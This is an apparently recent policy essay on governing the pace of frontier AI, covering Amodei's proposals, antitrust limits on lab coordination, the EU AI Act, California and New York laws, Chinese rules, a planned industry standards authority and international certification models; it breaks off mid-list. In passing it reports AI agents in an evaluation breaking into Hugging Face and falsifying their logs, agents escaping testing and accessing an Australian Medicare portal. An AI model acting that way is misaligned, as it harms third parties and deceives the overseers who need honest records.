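Amodei had made that promise in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that his position had hardened because AI was beginning to help build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted to slow the growth of capabilities, rather than halt it, by enough to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

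His plan starts with evaluators inside every frontier lab. Labs in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, in practice mostly China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

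The order makes sense in game-theoretic terms. Evaluators expose cheating sooner and make each lab's estimate of the others more accurate, which helps in either game. The labs would then have some grounds for trusting an agreement on pace. But evaluators can only report what they see in labs that let them in, and a limit on pace is hard to check. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance than tests in the atmosphere.

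Competitors responded unusually warmly to the essay. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan, and Musk didn't commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

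Mark Zuckerberg was less receptive: ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He favoured leaving restraint to each company's judgement over an agreement between companies. If a leading lab openly prefers this, the others can hardly put the chance of universal restraint above two-thirds.

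Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Several critics soon argued that industry leaders might do so if they thought the regulation would bankrupt their smaller competitors first.

The reaction from China was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. The newspaper often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, and Xi asked Trump in November for a joint effort to keep people in control of AI. Still, the objection has some force. Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American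 lead, and he supported tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models. Chinese labs were therefore being asked to restrain themselves while they were behind and the leader tried to stay ahead. In an assurance game both players must prefer mutual restraint to a race, and it's not obvious that the weaker player should on these terms.

### Agreement or law

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that both want labs to demonstrate better safeguards before they pass successive levels of capability. OpenAI relies on standards that the labs agree among themselves, while Amodei wants a law.

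OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on 22 November for shared measures of progress and agreement on how labs should improve monitoring before each threshold. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive, and Amodei welcomed the decision. If every lab did the same, each would know more about how close its rivals were, and fewer would race out of suspicion alone.

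The measure has problems, some of which Pachocki admits. Perplexity is hard to compare across labs, and it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous while its score hardly moved. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check. Diario TI adds that the proposal names no first limit, no verifier and no consequence for a lab that ignores it. In the repeated game, this means labs are invited to show restraint, but no one is in place to notice cheating or respond to it.

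Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to develop the next one. In September he had argued that regulation was the most effective way to control the pace of frontier development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". An effective law deters racing and spares each lab from having to guess what the others will do. But an American law binds only labs under American authority, so a lab that mainly fears a Chinese rival would still have to guess what that rival will do.

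Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it. His answer would help show whether his objection depends on what rivals do. If he says yes, his objection is about trust, and better verification could eventually meet it. If he says no, Anthropic wants to continue even when everyone else stops, and no assurance from China would change that.

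The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the whole programme would protect Anthropic and other large companies, because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. Both critics have their own interests or politics, but companies can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy, and a slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead when it began.

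### What competitors may agree on

A waiver came up because American competition law may forbid the bargain that both games support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The law generally rests on the assumption that customers benefit when rivals hurry to offer better products, so an agreement not to hurry appears harmful.

Competition law may already allow labs to share a good deal of information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns. Such sharing covered technical matters, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, and excluded prices, output and business plans. By analogy, members of the Frontier Model Forum can probably exchange warnings about flaws, which help each of them improve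 the product it competes with. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together in April 2026 against Chinese copying of their models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with the other two for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

An agreement on pace is different. If the same three companies promised each other not to release a stronger model before March, customers would go without a product that at least one of them might have sold. For this reason, a legal analysis on Mondaq places coordination on release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation close to the legal limit. Each company can slow itself down as much as it likes, but a coordinated slowdown may raise greater concerns. This is nearly the distinction between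 unilateral caution and reciprocal restraint, and the law gives companies more room for unilateral caution.

A safety motive may not help much in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The labs would have to present a common threshold as closer to a technical standard, which courts usually treat more leniently.

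Even a public promise may carry some legal risk. In a 2006 case, a publisher of advertising inserts offered, on a call with investors, to stop competing on price if its rival did the same, and the FTC treated the offer as an unlawful invitation to collude. A lab's pledge to slow down if every competitor does has a similar form, although its purpose is quite different and a court might well recognize that.

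The companies have little official guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for barriers to keep challengers out. His predecessor Lina Khan, who seldom agrees with him, also saw no need for special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that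 the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

The Justice Department was more open to talking. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said in September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet with any lab that had a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This is a much bigger request than a waiver for conversations, and companies would need such an exemption to limit their pace together.

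Congress had considered the narrow version before any of this. Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reported in September that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had worked on an antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, and had secured it at one stage that year. The idea met resistance once it became public. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes lawmakers who worried that it would strengthen the largest companies.

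Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. A lab could, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

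The sceptics are probably right that the labs can tell each other about flaws and run joint tests without an exemption. But guidance gives them much weaker protection for an agreement on pace. Agencies use it to explain what they intend to do, but it doesn't bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs, who have already sued AI companies over alleged pacing. Only Congress can remove that risk. It could exempt an agreement between the labs, or make one unnecessary by imposing the same limit on all of them.

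## Who makes, interprets and enforces the rules

By early December 2026 Congress had done neither. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, described the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". That describes Washington fairly, but the European Union and some American states already have binding laws on frontier models. These laws come with what Hart called secondary rules, which let legislatures amend them and courts decide what they mean, whereas nobody has that authority over the promises made in Seoul.

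### The European law and its code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever its headquarters are. The company must document how it built the model, tell businesses that build on it what it can do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must then also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

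The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which appeared in July 2025, specifies details such as how long a lab can take to report an incident before the delay is undue. A lab has two days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines give the rule the determinacy that Franck wanted, which most of the labs' promises lack.

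Labs must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A lab that follows the Code has an accepted way to show that it complies, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A lab that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The Code suits a field that changes quickly because experts can revise it without asking the European Parliament to reopen the Act.

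OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the whole Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying the rest would harm innovation. Meta signed none of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, so he objected more to the Commission's reading of the law than to having one. No Chinese lab was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

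Mistral signed the Code but never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. If it offers a model with systemic risk, the Code requires it to write a framework for the AI Office. The public might still not see that framework, since signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### The Commission's first case

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million.

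The summer's break-ins gave the Commission its first occasion to use these powers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at organisations that evaluate models. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models.

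This was legally only a preliminary step, though much of the press called it an investigation. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning in early December to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

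Both companies have an obvious defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such a case. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

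The official's reading fits the purpose of the Act better than it fits the wording. It would be strange for a safety law to excuse a lab because its agents were still in testing when they broke into someone else's computers. But a company needs to know which law governs an experiment before running it, and under this reading it may find out only when the experiment goes wrong.

A company can challenge a Commission fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. This is an ordinary example of Hart's rule of adjudication, and nothing else in frontier AI comes as close to one. But the judges would interpret only European law, and they might take years to rule. Bloomberg also warns that the cases could worsen relations with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

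### Laws in the American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to companies that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full documents go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Safety framework |
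| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The Code generally expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | The lab must describe its use of outsiders, but need not hire any | No duty to hire an auditor |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

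The deadlines are less comparable than they look because the laws cover different events. The Code lists serious cyberattacks as a separate category. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might qualify in California only because the agents falsified their logs. A developer could therefore have to report the same event to the EU but not to California.

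The definition of an incident determines how much a government learns, because there are too many events for any regulator to read a report on each one properly. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds.

California also leaves the most important choices to developers, each of which sets the capability thresholds in the framework it must publish and follow. A developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state has thus made two of the promises from Seoul enforceable without making them stricter, so a developer that promises little on a subject has few commitments there for the state to enforce.

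OpenAI sees the state laws as progress towards a single standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls the process "reverse federalism", meaning that the states align with one another while the federal government works towards a national rule. He counts Illinois, the latest state to advance frontier legislation, as part of this process. Lehane is OpenAI's chief lobbyist, and the company has an interest in this account because it would rather obey one law than fifty. Still, New York did rewrite its act to resemble California's SB 53. SB 53 also lets state officials accept an incident report made under a federal rule that is at least as strict, a modest form of mutual recognition.

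A national rule might also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What China requires

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, longer than either the EU or California, but its rules mostly address different dangers. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. As in Europe, the rules don't cover a model that a company is still developing and hasn't offered to the public.

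Chinese regulators have been more willing than Western ones to specify a test and a cutoff. Guidance issued in 2024 told companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and check that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. A model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a harmless list. An outsider with the same questions could tell fairly easily whether a model had passed. But the guidance mainly covered political content, discrimination, privacy and similar topics, so a model could score perfectly and still greatly help someone make a biological weapon.

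China's binding rules contain little about the extreme risks that the Seoul commitments address. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. Z.ai's reliance on Chinese regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised, is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

Since November 2025, China has generally given network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The duty is designed for operators whose own networks are affected, so it would suit a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face better than a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI.

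The laws are converging in form. Legislators in the EU, California and New York all expect a lab to write down how it handles severe risks and to report serious incidents to officials. They agree much less about which risks are severe enough to count, and Chinese law starts from a different list of risks.

### One practice for the world, or one for each market

A lab that sells in many countries can follow the strictest law everywhere or adapt to each market. Which is cheaper depends on what the law regulates. Training a frontier model is so expensive that labs don't want to train a separate one for each market. If European law makes a lab test more thoroughly whether its model helps with weapons, and fix the problems it finds, customers in Brazil get the safer model too. But a lab can easily turn a filter, or the whole product, on or off by country. In 2024 Meta's licence for the image-reading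 models in its Llama 3.2 family excluded people and companies based in the EU.

A rule that influences how a model is trained can affect the model's behavior outside the country that made the rule. China's rule applied only to services for the public in China. When DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in 2025, people outside China could run it on their own computers, beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. The model still avoided many political questions or gave the official Chinese answer, because the training the rule had encouraged was part of the model.

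Publication works in much the same way, because people in Kenya can read a framework that a lab posts online to comply with California law. Five labs published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence that regional laws can change disclosure worldwide. There is less evidence that they change how labs behave. A lab that fears European enforcement could release a model in the United States first and delay the European release, without changing its testing.

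### The labs' own standards authority

By July 2026, two months before Amodei asked for common safety standards, the heads of the three leading labs had proposed different bodies to set or enforce them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman preferred a US-led forum of countries. Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for a standards body that the federal government would supervise.

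Hassabis's proposal went furthest. Labs would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says participation would start as voluntary and later be required to release a model in the United States. The White House considered a version of this plan and drafted an order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

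The three labs were discussing a joint body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by 4 December.

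The watchdog's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, set guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how the labs' voluntary commitments should work in practice. The last task is the most valuable for shared norms, because each lab now interprets its own commitments. The founders haven't decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. Some think that CAISI, the American government's testing institute, has too few resources to do the testing alone.

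#### What FINRA can do

The labs' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA's staff and board write a proposed rule and send it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. Every FINRA member must follow the approved rules.

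FINRA also sends examiners to its members to inspect their records, and it can demand documents and testimony from a firm and its staff. If the examiners find a serious violation, FINRA's enforcement lawyers can bring a case before a hearing panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

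Expulsion from FINRA is a powerful threat because federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges were uneasy about letting a private body close a business on its own authority.

The labs' plan so far includes very little machinery for making, interpreting and enforcing rules. No law would require a lab to join, and no federal regulator would approve the rules or hear appeals. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders haven't set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without the power to demand records, its examiners would see only what a lab chose to show them. Expulsion would embarrass a lab but wouldn't stop it from releasing new models.

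Having only three members would also make the authority fragile. Any one of the labs funding it could cripple it by leaving, whereas FINRA can lose one of its thousands of firms without much harm to its budget or reputation. The founders haven't settled who else may join. 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the authority's rules might cover them later if their models became capable enough. If so, the authority would begin with the three companies that the Future of Life Institute graded highest and have no power over those with the lowest grades.

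### What follows a breach today

Most of the consequences a lab could now face for breaking a commitment depend on whether the commitment also appears in a law or a contract.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or restricted access to the EU | European Commission | Disputed reach over models still in testing |
| State fine | California's attorney general, and New York's from 2027 | Small next to a large lab's revenue |
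| Federal action over deception | Federal Trade Commission | Applies only if the company misled people |
| Lost contracts | Governments and business customers | Customers may punish caution too |
| Bad publicity | Rivals, researchers, journalists | Outsiders have to find the breach first |

On 30 September an official at the FTC, which handles consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. No federal statute specifies how a lab must test a frontier model, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when a company broke its own privacy policy. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after such a case, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

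If the FTC treated safety frameworks like privacy policies, it could hold labs to promises they had made voluntarily. This would strengthen enforcement, but it would also encourage lawyers to add more hedges such as "may consider", which most frameworks already contain.

Customers are less reliable enforcers. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contracts were at risk because it had kept its own rules, and it challenged the government in court.

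Amodei has more faith in the market for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that other companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and labs compete fiercely for them. But he offers no figures and is describing his own company's success. The mechanism also works only for practices that job applicants can see, and it has little effect on a lab whose recruits don't care about them.

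The Future of Life Institute publishes grades for AI companies, but evidently doesn't think publicity is enough. It urged OpenAI to make its safety thresholds "externally enforceable", to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

Australia gave the most direct response to a breach. On 10 November its government published the recommendations of a review into the OpenAI agent that had got into the Medicare statistics portal. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The criticism of the disclosure assumes that OpenAI owed Australia prompt notice, although no agreement between them had set that standard.

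The government announced the same day that it would legislate. Frontier labs that want to operate in Australia would have to report incidents rapidly, accept independent evaluations and publish safety frameworks, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has yet to publish a draft law, a start date or a definition of which models count. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement doesn't limit how officials could use what companies report. American aviation solved that problem for pilots long ago, and the Australian review recommends exploring protections for those who report.

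Broken commitments often have no consequences. The governments that collected the Seoul promises took no visible action against the companies that missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

### Who could settle a dispute

The White House Accord names nobody who could decide whether a company's auditor is independent enough, for example if Google accused OpenAI of breaking the Accord by hiring one who wasn't and OpenAI disagreed. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed on dates, with auditors due by the end of 2026 and a first board review by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't help anyone decide whether the auditor is independent.

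The Frontier Model Forum's mandates don't give it authority to rule on a member's conduct either. They are to identify good practices and support standards, advance research, and help companies and governments share information.

Google could go to court, but it would first have to turn the accusation into a legal claim. American law lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising that harms its business, so if OpenAI had attracted customers by advertising its auditor as independent, a judge might have to decide what "independent" meant. In Europe, a company that builds products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the AI Act, but neither this process nor a false advertising suit was designed to settle what a voluntary promise means.

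FINRA would be a more useful model for the labs here than they seem to realize. Besides regulating brokerages, it runs an arbitration service, where its members must generally take their business disputes with each other. Reports of the labs' plan don't mention anything similar, although arbitration doesn't require a government supervisor, only that members agree in advance to accept the result. An arbitrator who published reasons would also build a record of what the commitments mean, for use in later disputes.

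States have even fewer ways to settle disputes. Under the Council of Europe's convention, the one treaty on AI, parties that disagree must negotiate or choose another peaceful means. The International Court of Justice could hear a case only if both sides consented. A state that regarded another's AI rules as a disguised trade barrier could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the WTO's appeal body hasn't been able to hear cases since 2019, and a trade complaint wouldn't settle whether a lab had tested a model properly. If the United States and China disagreed about what human control of military AI requires, their presidents or negotiators would have to resolve it themselves.

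### Should the labs write the rules?

The strongest reason to let AI companies write the rules is that they know the most. The Council on Foreign Relations' contributors, two of whom used to work on AI for the American government, observe that the people able to test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies. A test written into a statute may be out of date before the statute takes effect. An industry body could revise the test every few months, and its members would find it harder to dismiss the test as the work of people who had never trained a model.

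Nuclear power provides a good precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's improvement plans were inadequate, and the owner's top executives soon left. The utilities had a strong common interest because another accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. Fladgate reports that Musk has proposed that labs test one another's models before release, which appeals to much the same interest.

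But the institute worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to sign a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside checks and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had been reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. They suspected that poor performers had joined to benefit from the other members' reputations. The labs' authority, as reported, looks more like that of Responsible Care than that of the nuclear institute.

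David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, also fears that strict rules would entrench the largest labs. In a passage quoted by Ya Libnan, he writes that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses with many small custom models could not. He was criticising Amodei's plan for legislation, but his argument applies equally to standards that the labs write themselves. People in the industry have told reporters that the authority might become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models who would have no say in the standards.

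The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as California and New York do with a revenue threshold. This answers most of Sacks' point about small custom models. It doesn't help a new lab that grows past the threshold and has to follow standards its rivals designed around their own methods. A small company can also still pose a serious danger, since others can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. A fairer remedy would be to give newcomers and open developers seats on the body before it writes its first standard, though the body would then lose some of the speed that is supposed to justify it.

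Dave Karpf is more worried about accountability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make the dangers worse, but he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad rule, but not the board of a private authority. Appointing respected experts may not help. The founders have considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, among others, as scientific advisers, but Barnes runs METR, which already works inside two of the labs that the authority would judge, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

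Another concern is who pays the evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations compares labs that pay for their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces the problem by giving members of the public more board seats than the industry has, although this doesn't guarantee that those members will keep putting the public first. The council's contributors want neutral funders to pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and industry money to go into shared testing tools. This division is sensible because it keeps the labs' expertise available without letting them pay for the definition they have to meet.

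Amodei thinks even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, InfoCom reports. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to run mandatory tests, officials to have the power to block a model, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks this is still too weak, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

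An American statute could make membership of the authority compulsory, but it wouldn't make the authority's judgements acceptable in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Chinese labs would have even less reason to accept it, since the three founders have been working together to stop them from copying American models.

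## What the missing parts would require

Foreign governments might accept an American lab's safety work if they trusted the officials who supervise the lab. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds on that idea by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies.

### Certifying the regulator

To get a certificate, a country such as Japan would have to pass laws requiring licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest example thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for training a model and 1,000 suitable chips for a data centre. The organisation would check that Japan had these laws and could enforce them, but Japanese officials would inspect the labs. A country too small to run its own agency could ask the organisation to inspect its labs.

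Members would refuse AI products, and goods made with AI, from countries without a certificate, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Punishing a rule-breaker is expensive, so each government usually prefers to leave it to the others. The proposal would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default, and members would have to act together to prevent it.

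The design also protects secrets. A foreign inspector who studied OpenAI's training methods might take them home, but one who studied the American regulator would learn much less. The drawback is that the organisation may have to set standards without fully understanding the technology. If a government recommended a limit but declined to explain it, other governments would have less reason to adopt it.

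The trade ban is the weakest part. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. Countries would also have to enforce the ban against the United States, the largest producer, which has no federal licensing of frontier models and so would start without a certificate. Its allies would have to stop buying American AI or make an exception. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the system.

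### How aviation does it

Airlines already work under a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits whether each government supervises its airlines properly. The American aviation regulator also assesses foreign governments itself. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating. The restriction applied even to well-run airlines, which gave them a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

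China uses the same standards. It recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's, whatever China's relations with that country. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of this improvement, so we can't infer from these figures what the audits achieved.

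An aircraft has to land, so the destination country can turn it away. A crash is public, and investigators usually find the cause. No government expects to gain by letting its own airliners crash, but one might hope to gain by letting a lab skip a test and finish a better model sooner. The 52 governments that negotiated ICAO's founding convention wanted much the same thing, and they needed only about a month.

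### How finance does it

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Working in steps, it has influenced banking laws in most of the world without a treaty.

1. **Recommendations.** The FATF publishes 40 recommendations. For example, governments should make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding.
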